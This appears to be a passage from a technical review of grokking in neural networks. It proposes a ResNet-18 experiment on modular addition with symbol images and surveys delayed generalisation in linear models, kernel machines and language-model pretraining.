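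Grouping by the correct answer had mixed results. The fastest run generalised after 2,000 epochs, compared with 5,500 for a run with the same starting weights but no second objective. But 8 of the 30 runs did not generalise in time, while every run without the second objective did. Howe linked these failures to growing weights and found that keeping the weight norm down prevented them. The results are good evidence that the wrong structure can block generalisation, but they only weakly support the claim that the right structure reliably speeds it up.

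A network can generalise sooner without being given information about the task. Kazanskii (2026), in *How to Tame Grokking*, penalised hidden representations that spread over too many dimensions, without specifying which dimensions the network should use. On modular addition, the mean time to generalise fell from about 362,000 steps to about 7,000. Very strong penalties sometimes prevented generalisation, as did some that took effect too abruptly. The speed-up is consistent with the failure of Jeong and colleagues' random dimensions, because training still determined which dimensions Kazanskii's networks kept.

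A task for testing ResNet-18 should hide its structure at first, using arbitrary symbols whose appearance gives no clue to their order or how they combine. Jeong and colleagues' method does not apply directly to pictures, because the network first has to turn the pixels into a representation of each symbol. But an experimenter can still control how much of the structure the pictures reveal.

### Arithmetic from pixels

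Neural networks can learn arithmetic from images. *Visual Learning of Arithmetic Operations* (2015) describes a network that learned addition from pictures of numbers. *Image-to-image Neural Network for Addition and Subtraction* (Ivashkin, 2020) describes a convolutional network that takes a picture of a sum of two-digit numbers and draws the answer, sometimes incorrectly.

Bloice, Roth and Holzinger (2019), in *Performing Arithmetic Using a Neural Network Trained on Digit Permutation Pairs*, came closer to testing generalisation. They trained a convolutional network on images of two handwritten digits side by side, labelled with their sum, and tested it on digit pairs missing from the training set. Accuracy was above 90% on some splits of the pairs.

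These results are encouraging, but ordinary addition has an easier solution than modular addition. A network can give each digit a size, add the two sizes and choose the nearest total, even if it processes the digits separately until the last layer. This method doesn't work for modular addition, because the answers wrap round.

Kim and colleagues removed this shortcut. They used the letters A to W for the numbers 0 to 22, and trained a one-layer diffusion transformer to draw the letter for the sum modulo 23. They used a ResNet-18 only to grade the drawings. With one fixed picture of each letter, accuracy on new pairs stayed near chance long after the transformer had fitted the training pairs, and then rose to nearly 100%.

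In this run, the network processed each letter as a single piece. When Kim and colleagues cut each letter into four pieces, the delay grew. This is encouraging for ResNet-18, which also has to assemble each symbol from smaller parts, although a transformer combines them differently.

Their test set had only about 28 pairs, because 23 letters give 276 unordered pairs and 90% of those were in the training set. Each test pair therefore accounted for more than three percentage points of accuracy. A larger modulus would allow a more precise test, with lower chance accuracy and a smaller training fraction.

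### A proposed experiment

The following experiment is only a proposal. Each image shows two of 97 symbols side by side, and the label is the sum of their numbers modulo 97. The network is a ResNet-18 with 97 outputs.

If order does not matter and a symbol can appear twice, 97 symbols form 97 × 98 / 2 = 4,753 pairs. Each of the 97 answers has exactly 49 pairs, so chance accuracy is 1/97, or about 1%. Training on 30% of the pairs uses about 1,426 and leaves about 3,327 for testing. On average, each answer then has about 15 training pairs, and each symbol appears in about 29.

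The test set must hold out pairs of symbols rather than individual symbols. The symbols are arbitrary, so a network can't work out which number an unseen symbol represents. Holding out pairs lets the network see every symbol many times during training, so only the combinations are new at test time.

Each symbol could be a fixed pattern of 16 × 16 random black and white pixels. Two fit side by side in a 32 × 32 image, with blank space above and below. Written numerals would be worse because some share digits, as 41 and 47 do, and the network could use that to learn partial rules. The patterns should also be easy to tell apart. When Prieto and colleagues represented each number by only 14 random bits, the pairs were hard to memorise and the delay before generalisation disappeared. With 256 pixels per symbol, the patterns overlap much less.

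Modular addition is a better choice here than a task with two answers. With 97 answers, a plateau in test accuracy near 1% is much easier to distinguish from partial learning than a plateau at 50%, which is chance with two answers. A two-answer task can still produce delayed generalisation. Google PAIR trained a small network to judge whether the first three digits in a string of thirty 1s and 0s contained an odd number of 1s. Test accuracy stayed at chance while the network memorised 1,200 strings, and then rose sharply. Such strings would be easy to draw, but Truong and colleagues found no delay on a similar task.

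### Mirror pairs

The first risk is that a training image of (a, b) can reveal the answer to a test image of (b, a), since a + b equals b + a.

A short calculation supports this as the reason for the 20% plateau in Manir and Rupa's reference run, whose network adds its representations of the two numbers and so gives both orders the same answer. With a random 1,882 of the 9,409 ordered pairs in the training set, the expected share of test examples whose mirror image was also there is

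(9,312 / 9,409) × (1,882 / 9,408) ≈ 19.8%.

The first factor leaves out pairs such as (5, 5), which have no separate mirror image. The second is the chance that a test example's mirror image landed in the training set. Once the network had fitted its training set perfectly, it had to get all the test examples with mirror images in that set right. Its test accuracy on the plateau was 19.9%, so pairs that were new in both orders contributed almost nothing. Manir and Rupa describe this plateau as near chance, which is accurate for the new pairs.

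*Deciphering Two Training Clocks in Grokking via Deep Linear Network Theory* (2026) uses a similar network for addition modulo 113. The test accuracy of any network of this kind will plateau at about the training fraction if a random split separates a + b from b + a.

Although ResNet-18 can learn to tell the two orders apart, it applies the same filters on both sides of the image and its average pooling discards most information about position, so some answers would probably leak if one order were in the training set and the other in the test set. Splitting the unordered pairs, as Kim and colleagues did, prevents this by keeping both orders of a pair in the same set. The training set then has about 2,820 images, and none of them is a test image with its symbols swapped. Random left-right flips, which are common in image training, should be off because they would swap the symbols and reverse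 their patterns.

This stricter split leaves less to learn from. If an experimenter puts a fraction f of the ordered pairs in the training set at random, the share of unordered pairs that appear in at least one order is about

1 − (1 − f)².

For Manir and Rupa's f = 0.2, this is 36%. To reach 30%, f would have to be about 0.16. A training fraction of 30% here is therefore a harder test than 30% in most studies of modular addition, and it could fall below the critical training-set size. Runs with 40% and 50% would guard against using too small a training set.

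### Where the two symbols meet

ResNet-18 averages its last feature maps over the whole image, then applies a linear layer. If no feature before the averaging depends on both symbols, the network cannot solve the task.

To see why, suppose each value in the final maps depends on only one of the symbols. After averaging, the features are a contribution from the left symbol plus a contribution from the right one. The linear layer keeps them separate, so the score for answer c is

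s_c(a, b) = u_c(a) + v_c(b),

with any constant included in u_c. Now take the smallest case, with two symbols, 0 and 1, and addition modulo 2. The answer is 1 if the symbols differ and 0 if they match, which is the logical operation XOR. Let d(a, b) be the score for answer 1 minus the score for answer 0. It is also a sum of one term for each symbol:

d(a, b) = u(a) + v(b).

To be right every time, the network needs d(0, 1) and d(1, 0) to be positive, and d(0, 0) and d(1, 1) to be negative. But

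d(0, 0) + d(1, 1) = u(0) + u(1) + v(0) + v(1) = d(0, 1) + d(1, 0).

The left side would have to be negative and the right side positive, which is impossible.

A similar argument works for 97 symbols. If the left symbol is fixed and the right one runs through all 97, the correct answer takes each of its 97 values exactly once. The same is true if the right symbol is fixed instead. The correct answer's average score over the whole table therefore equals the average score of all answers. The network can't be right for every pair, because the correct answer would then always have the highest score, and its average would be higher than the average of all answers.

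Ordinary addition escapes this argument because the answer does not run through every possible value when one number is fixed. The separate scores

s_c(a, b) = 2c(a + b) − c²

are highest when c = a + b. A convolutional network that can add ordinary digits may therefore still be unable to add modulo 97.

A network that never combines the symbols has 2 × 97 × 97 = 18,818 values of u and v to adjust and only 1,426 pairs to fit, so it could well memorise the training set. It would then never generalise, which would be easy to mistake for evidence that ResNet-18 cannot grok.

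Whether this happens depends on how far apart the symbols are. In the usual version of ResNet-18 for small images, the first filter is 3 × 3 pixels and there is no early pooling. A value in the second pair of blocks then depends on a square of at most 25 × 25 pixels. In the third pair, the square grows to 53 × 53, which is larger than the whole 32 × 32 image, and several layers remain to combine the symbols. If the symbols were much further apart, the network might only be able to combine them in the last few layers or at the final average.

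It is also possible to check a trained network for this problem. For one answer c and any two left symbols a and a′ and right symbols b and b′, calculate

s_c(a, b) + s_c(a′, b′) − s_c(a, b′) − s_c(a′, b).

This is always zero if the network processes the symbols separately. A nonzero value means it combines them somehow, though not necessarily in the right way.

### More than one drawing of each symbol

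If each symbol is always drawn the same way, recognising the symbols is easy and nearly all the difficulty is in the arithmetic. Handwritten symbols would make this more like an ordinary image task, but the network would also have to learn to recognise them, which could hide the delay between memorising and generalising.

Kim and colleagues found this when they varied the number of pictures of each letter. With four pictures, accuracy on new pairs jumped before training accuracy had finished rising. With 256, their one-layer network did not generalise at all, even when they made it wider. After they added a layer that could sort the pictures by letter before combining them, accuracy on new pairs reached 94%. They call this grokking too, but they compare its learning curves to those with four pictures, which showed no clear gap between memorising and generalising.

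ResNet-18 has many layers in which to recognise the symbols, so it might cope better with varied drawings. But the extra variety would also make the training set harder to memorise, much as data augmentation does for photographs. The first experiment should therefore use one drawing per symbol. A later one could add more drawings and use two separate test sets:

- New pairs made from familiar drawings, to test the arithmetic.
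- Familiar pairs made from new drawings, to test recognition.

If accuracy rises late only on the new drawings, the network has learned to recognise the symbols better but has not grokked modular addition.

Another version could make the structure visible. The picture for the number n could contain several rows of stripes, with the stripes in each row shifted sideways by a different multiple of n/97 of their spacing. Adding two numbers would then correspond to adding their shifts. If the time needed to find the right representation causes the delay in ResNet-18, the delay should be shorter with these pictures than with the random patterns. The experimenter would have to check that the network memorised both kinds of picture equally quickly, since the stripes might also change how hard the images are to tell apart.

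### Controls and possible results

The experiment needs these controls:

- **A small transformer.** Train it on the same pairs, with each number as a separate input symbol instead of a picture. If it does not generalise, the training set is probably too small for a fair test of ResNet-18.
- **Shuffled labels.** Shuffle the answers among all 4,753 pairs, keeping the same answer for both orders. The blog post *Grokking Modular Arithmetics* notes that a network can memorise a random operation of this kind but cannot generalise, because there is no pattern to find. Test accuracy should therefore stay at about 1%. With 3,327 test pairs, luck alone should rarely take it above 1.6%, so a higher figure would suggest that answers are leaking from the training set.
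- **Batch normalisation on and off.** The version without it will probably need its own learning rate.
- **A range of weight decay.** With AdamW and a learning rate of 0.001, suitable values would be 0, 0.01, 0.03, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. The results should record memorisation time for each.
- **Several random seeds.** Five seeds for each setting would give 60 runs at each training fraction, counting both versions of batch normalisation.
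- **A fixed number of steps.** A budget of 300,000 steps, chosen in advance, would be enough for weight decay of 0.01 to shrink the weights about twentyfold if nothing pushed them back up.

Batch size also matters. Jeong and colleagues found a long delay between memorisation and generalisation when every training step used the whole training set, but almost no delay with small batches. Measured in passes through the data, small batches made generalisation about forty times faster and memorisation about three times slower. The main runs should therefore use all the training images at each step, with a smaller set of runs in ordinary batches to test whether the delay also appears in normal ResNet training.

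For a run to count as grokking, training accuracy should reach 99% while test accuracy is still below 5%. Test accuracy should stay there for at least five times as long as memorisation took, and later rise above 95%. The transformer helps to interpret the other results:

| Transformer | ResNet-18 | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Groks | Groks | ResNet-18 can grok when the task is suitable |
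| Groks | Memorises but never generalises | The symbols may not be combining properly, or weight decay may be too weak for the number of steps |
| Groks | Learns training and test pairs together | Something about ResNet-18, its training or the pictures removes the delay |
| Groks | Never memorises | Weight decay may be too strong, or the learning rate may be unsuitable |
| Never generalises | Never generalises | The training set is probably too small |
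| Learns training and test pairs together | Learns training and test pairs together | The training fraction is probably too large |

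## Is grokking general to deep learning?

Researchers have produced delayed generalisation in linear classifiers and other models without layers, so it is not confined to deep learning. But there seems to be no published case of a long plateau near chance in the ordinary training of an image classifier or a large language model. Researchers have drawn three conclusions about how general grokking is, and each leads to different expectations for ResNet-18.

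### Three answers

Humayun and colleagues make the broadest claim, that deep networks always grok if tested on the right inputs. Besides testing networks on images, they trained a 12-layer transformer to predict the next character in Shakespeare, and its accuracy on adversarially altered text representations rose late in training. The sceptics Alan Jeffares and Mihaela van der Schaar accept part of this claim in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, agreeing that robustness and performance on unfamiliar kinds of input can keep improving after ordinary validation accuracy has levelled off.

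This answer is almost impossible to refute. If a late rise in accuracy on any set of inputs counts as grokking, a researcher who finds none can always try another set. The claim is testable only if the researcher chooses the inputs in advance, for a reason unrelated to when the network learns them.

Jeffares and van der Schaar see grokking as an edge case caused by particular training settings. They point out that it appears mostly on small algorithmic datasets, that it weakens as the dataset grows, and that producing it on other data has usually required greatly enlarged initial weights. Xu and colleagues, who proved that ridge regression can grok, also attribute the delayed generalization to specific training conditions, and conclude that it can be avoided without changing the architecture or learning algorithm.

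*Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) shows how much grokking can depend on weight decay. A network with about 12,000 parameters, trained on 80% of the addition table modulo 10, grokked in 20% of runs without weight decay, 27% with a weight decay of 0.01, 90% with 0.1 and none with 1. A grokking rate for this network therefore means little unless the weight decay is also given.

But the usual settings are neither sufficient nor necessary for grokking. In *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (2025), large starting weights and a small weight decay produced a late drop in test error without good generalisation. The error fell because the shrinking weights made the outputs smaller. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports that networks grokked modular addition and subtraction with no weight decay, while their weight norm grew. Settings can lengthen or remove a delay,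 but which settings work depends on the task.

The third answer is that grokking occurs on tasks with a compact rule that is slow to find, whatever the architecture. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) argue in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* that a learner that penalises both error and complexity will memorise first and then move slowly towards a simple solution under three conditions: simpler solutions generalise better, a complex solution that fits the training data is easy to reach, and a simple one is hard to reach. This argument assumes nothing about neurons or layers. It also fits the contrast between arithmetic, where one rule explains the whole table, and photographs, where many partial rules each help a little.

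The phrase "whatever the architecture" needs qualifying, because how slowly a network learns a rule depends on the features it starts with. The rule behind the Ising snapshots is compact, for example, but a convolutional network starts much closer to it than a fully connected one does. So even if this answer is right, a task can bring out grokking in one architecture and not in another.

### Linear models that generalise late

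The simplest delays occur in models that have no features to discover. Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai (2023), in *Grokking in Linear Estimators*, trained one linear model to copy another from N random examples with d input features each. They counted an answer as correct if its squared error was below a small threshold. The delay depends mainly on the ratio r = d/N. When r is below 1, training and test loss both fall to zero, and late in training they are related by

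test loss ≈ training loss / (1 − √r)².

For r = 0.9, the test loss is about 380 times the training loss, so it passes the threshold much later. With a learning rate η and a very strict threshold, the delay is about

ln(1/(1 − √r)) / (2η(1 − √r)²) steps.

At η = 0.01, this gives about 40 steps for r = 0.1 and 56,000 for r = 0.9. If r is above 1, there are too few examples for the test loss to ever reach zero.

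In the model Levi and colleagues study, training and test loss both fall smoothly, and the model doesn't change suddenly when test accuracy jumps. The jump comes from the threshold used to classify a continuous error as right or wrong. They conclude that a late rise in accuracy need not mark a change from memorising to understanding.

The same three researchers then studied a true classification task, which needs no such threshold. In *Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability* (2024), each example has one feature that separates the two classes and d noise features. The model is logistic regression, a linear classifier trained with cross-entropy. When d is more than half of N, the noise features alone can almost certainly separate the training examples, and the model never generalises perfectly. The model eventually generalises perfectly when d is less than half of N, but if d is only just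 below half, the noise features come close to separating the training examples, and the model can stay near the overfitted solution for an arbitrarily long time.

Gning and Dohmatob found a similar slowdown in their model, but near d = N, probably because they used squared error. Minimising squared error means matching the exact labels, which takes about as many noise features as examples, while a classifier only needs the correct sign for each example. Beck and colleagues conjecture that grokking generally happens near a critical point of this kind. Modular addition fits this conjecture, since its delay grows as the training set shrinks towards the smallest size that still allows generalisation.

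*On the Dynamics of Delayed Generalization in Linear Models* (Vedantam, Das and Lakshminarayanan, 2026) reports a delay that does not require data near such a threshold. The classifier computes w · x + b, and the best boundary between the classes has b = 0. Early in training, all the examples influence b. Later, the examples closest to the boundary dominate, and if most of these belong to one class, they push b away from zero. The boundary is then off by |b|/‖w‖. This error eventually shrinks because b settles at a fixed value while ‖w‖ keeps growing. But ‖w‖ grows only logarithmically with the number of steps, so halving the error requires squaring the number of steps, for example from 1,000 to 1,000,000.

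This delay affects accuracy itself, but accuracy doesn't have to plateau near chance. The classifier's direction can be roughly right early in training, while the position of its boundary takes much longer to correct. This is more like the late accuracy gains of a few points that ResNets make on photographs than the jump in modular arithmetic.

### Gaussian processes and kernel machines

Miller and colleagues had to set up linear regression carefully to make it grok. They used two training points, added three misleading features to the useful one, and started with a weight of 0.0005 on the useful feature and 0.9 on each of the others. Validation accuracy lagged behind training accuracy until about epoch 2,000, and in some runs it never reached 100%. The model did not grok without weight decay.

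A Gaussian process predicts the answer for a new input from its similarity to the training inputs. In these experiments, training adjusted how quickly similarity fell with distance. Gaussian processes generalised late on two classification tasks, even with ordinary starting values. One was a parity task with three relevant inputs and 37 irrelevant ones. The delay disappeared when the researchers removed the penalty on complexity.

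They also fitted a Gaussian process to a sine wave from three different starting points. Grokking occurred only from the starting point with low error but high complexity. This supports their account, but the model had so few parameters that the result is weak evidence of how a large network would behave.

Adding irrelevant inputs lengthened the delay in neural networks too. Miller and colleagues added 10 to 40 random bits to the inputs of six arithmetic tasks, and the delay grew roughly exponentially with the number of bits. But irrelevant detail alone is not enough to cause a delay, since photographs contain a lot of it and ResNets still learn to classify new ones early in training.

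The most informative of these results for the compact-rule answer comes from Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in non-neural models*. They used a recursive feature machine, which repeats three steps:

1. Fit a kernel machine, a model that predicts from similarities between inputs, exactly to the training data.
2. Measure which changes to the input affect its predictions most.
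3. Transform the inputs to emphasise those directions, and fit again.

For the second step, let J(x) be the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the input x. The machine averages over the n training examples:

G = (1/n) Σ J(xᵢ) J(xᵢ)ᵀ.

It then uses the square root of G to define the similarities in the next round. A kernel machine normally has fixed features, so this procedure adds feature learning without layers or gradient descent.

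On arithmetic modulo 61, training accuracy was 100% and training loss was zero at every round. Test accuracy stayed near zero for about eight rounds and then rose sharply to 100%. Test loss was also flat before the rise, even when measured for the correct answer alone, so the all-or-nothing scoring of accuracy cannot explain the jump.

The features did change during the plateau. For addition, part of the learned matrix gradually became circulant, meaning that each row is the row above shifted by one place, so the matrix treats numbers according to their distance around the clock. When Mallinar and colleagues transformed the inputs with random circulant matrices from the start, ordinary kernel machines learned the task easily, and neural networks learned it much faster. Much of the delay was therefore time spent finding this general structure.

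| Source | Model | What happens slowly | Is a complexity penalty needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levi and colleagues | Linear regression | Test loss falls below a threshold | No |
| Beck and colleagues | Logistic regression | The model stops relying on noise | No |
| Vedantam and colleagues | Linear classifier | The boundary returns to the right position | No |
| Miller and colleagues | Linear regression and Gaussian processes | A complex solution gives way to a simpler one | Yes |
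| Mallinar and colleagues | Kernel machine with feature learning | The model finds the structure of the task | No |

These results show that a delay requires neither depth nor neural features, but not that all delays have the same cause. In the linear models there is no hidden rule to discover, so the compact-rule explanation cannot account for every late rise in accuracy. The kernel machine supports that explanation well, but only on modular arithmetic, where neural networks were already known to grok. None of the five directly tests whether convolution or batch normalisation removes the delay, because none of these models has either.

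### Language models that see most data once

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a huge collection of text. It trains on most of that text about once, so there is no long period of repeated training on data it already fits. There is also no natural test set, because people judge the finished model on tasks such as mathematics and coding, not on predicting held-out text. Researchers looking for grokking in pretraining must first decide what counts as memorising and generalising.

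Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, studied ten saved versions, or checkpoints, of OLMoE, a 7-billion-parameter model. They counted a training passage i as memorised from step t* if its loss was low and stayed close to its final value:

ℓᵢ(t) ≤ ε and |ℓᵢ(t) − ℓᵢ(T)| ≤ δ for every checkpoint t ≥ t*,

where T is the final checkpoint. To measure generalisation, they lightly fine-tuned each checkpoint to follow instructions and tested it on benchmarks.

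They matched groups of training passages with similar benchmark questions and reported "local" grokking, in which scores on the questions rose after the loss on the matching passages had levelled off. This rise was delayed longer for passages whose loss levelled off later. They found no single moment when the model had memorised most of its data and then generalised.

The results from Li and colleagues are weak evidence for grokking in the original sense. A model can have a low loss on a passage it has never seen because it has learned from similar text, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that earlier work might count this as generalisation. They also grouped the benchmark questions by when the model began answering them correctly and continued to do so. This grouping makes each group's score rise at about that time, so only the timing relative to the training passages is informative.

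Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, also object that the fine-tuning could have caused some of the improvement and that there was no validation split. They built a substitute for the split from pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as "Paula references Robert" and "Paula reference Robert". A model is right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so chance is 50%. A pair counted as exposed if the key phrase from either sentence, such as "Paula references", appeared word for word in the pretraining text, and the unexposed pairs served as the test set.

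Researchers trained models with 35, 60 and 130 million parameters for 2,000 steps. On five grammatical patterns, the 60-million-parameter models usually reached 80% accuracy on exposed pairs 100 to 900 steps before they did on unexposed pairs. A sixth pattern showed no lag. To check whether the lag was an accident of how the pairs were divided, the researchers made 1,000 random splits with the same group sizes. These rarely produced lags as long.

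| | Modular arithmetic | Li and colleagues | Muckatira and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition of data | Often thousands of passes | About one pass | Little repetition |
| Sign of memorising | Near-perfect training accuracy | Low, stable loss on a passage | 80% accuracy on exposed pairs |
| Sign of generalising | High accuracy on held-out examples | Rising benchmark scores | 80% accuracy on unexposed pairs |

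The comparison between exposed and unexposed pairs is the closer analogue to grokking, and its random splits are the kind of check needed to support the broadest answer. But phrases that appear in the pretraining text probably also contain more common words, which a model learns sooner, and the random splits do not control for that. A phrase also counted as exposed if it appeared anywhere in the 2,000 steps, even after the model had begun to get the pair right. Reaching 80% on exposed pairs is well short of memorising them, so this is a lag between easier and harder examples that may or may not have the same cause as grokking.

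*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of AI models, concludes that nobody has yet shown that the quantitative findings from grokking experiments carry over to large-scale pretraining. The two settings differ in dataset size, weight decay and the number of passes over the data. Later stages of training are more like grokking experiments in that they often repeat small datasets. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that many passes over a few worked examples of reasoning can beat one pass over more examples, for the same number of training steps. This is a good reason to look for delayed generalization in fine-tuning, but a benefit from repetition doesn't establish that generalization is delayed.

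### What a ResNet-18 result would prove

A ResNet-18 trained on modular addition would show grokking if it memorised the training pairs, stayed near chance on new pairs for a long time and then learned to add them correctly. One clear case, repeated with several random seeds, would be enough to show that the architecture does not prevent grokking. If the network included batch normalisation, the same result would show that batch normalisation does not prevent it either.

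Grokking on the symbol task would not show that ordinary vision training groks. The task, by design, lacks the shared features that let a ResNet generalise early on photographs, and it uses about 1,400 training images without augmentation. Showing that ordinary training groks would require test accuracy to plateau near chance on photographs, with standard starting weights and correct labels. The 4,000-epoch run of ResNet-18 on correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images had no such plateau.

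The pattern of successes could also help to choose between the answers. A delay at only one of the six proposed strengths of weight decay would favour the view that grokking is a product of the settings. The compact-rule view would gain support if the delay appeared at most strengths that allowed memorisation, and shortened when striped pictures revealed the structure of the numbers. Neither outcome would count against the claim that every network groks on some set of inputs.

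A negative result is harder to interpret because it counts against the architecture only if a small transformer groks on the same data and split. In the proposed experiment, the transformer receives each number as a separate symbol while ResNet-18 receives pictures, so a difference between their results could come from the input format. Training a second transformer on the pictures would control for this.

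Both networks must also be tuned comparably, though not necessarily with the same settings. Manir and Rupa found that the gap between a transformer and a plain network changed substantially when they tuned weight decay separately for each. It is fairer to try the same number of settings and seeds for both networks, over a range that runs from too little weight decay to too much for each.

The number of seeds matters because whether a network groks can depend on chance. If a ResNet-18 grokked in 20% of runs at some setting, the chance that five runs would all fail is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. It would take 14 runs to bring that below 5%. After five failures in five runs, the true success rate could still be as high as 45%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The five seeds per setting in the proposed experiment are enough to find a common effect but not to rule out an occasional one. If every run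 failed, the next step would be to run perhaps 25 more seeds at the most promising setting. If those failed too, the 30 failures in total would lower the upper limit to about 10%.

### Early stopping and flat test curves

Grokking gives little reason to abandon early stopping when training a ResNet on photographs. Late gains in accuracy are usually a few points, and monitoring validation accuracy instead of validation loss can catch many of them. The case for training longer is stronger when the dataset is small, the network passes over it many times, and there is reason to think an exact rule produced the labels.

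In the proposed symbol experiment, the stopping rule should count steps rather than epochs, because each epoch is a single step. Das and colleagues ended some of their ResNet runs after 30 epochs without improvement, which is reasonable for CIFAR-10. The same rule could end the symbol experiment after 30 steps without improvement, but weight decay needs about 10,000 steps to act at a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 0.1. Saving checkpoints also protects against a late collapse like the one Prakash and Martin found on MNIST.

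Long training does not always lead to grokking. *Too Big to Think* (2025) describes a transformer with about 10.6 million parameters that reached roughly 98% accuracy on familiar arithmetic problems but, after 1.5 million steps, still answered none of 40 held-out problems correctly. This was a single run, and the held-out problems all combined the digits 5 and 7, so they may have been harder than a random selection. Its flat test curve would still have looked much like the early part of a run that groks.

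Measurements inside the network can sometimes distinguish the two, but the best ones need information that is rarely available during a new run. Mallinar and colleagues tracked progress by how circulant the features were, which requires knowing the structure of the solution, and by how closely they matched the finished model's features, which requires having already trained a model that generalises. Li and colleagues propose a more practical measure for models like OLMoE, which send each input through a few of many sub-networks. As benchmark scores rose, related inputs took more similar routes, with correlations of about −0.93 to −0.98 between the scores and the differences in route. But these correlations come from at most ten checkpoints of one model, and any two quantities that change steadily during training will be strongly correlated. They also cover only the period after scores had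 begun to rise, so they do not show whether the measure could have predicted the rise while the test curve was still flat.
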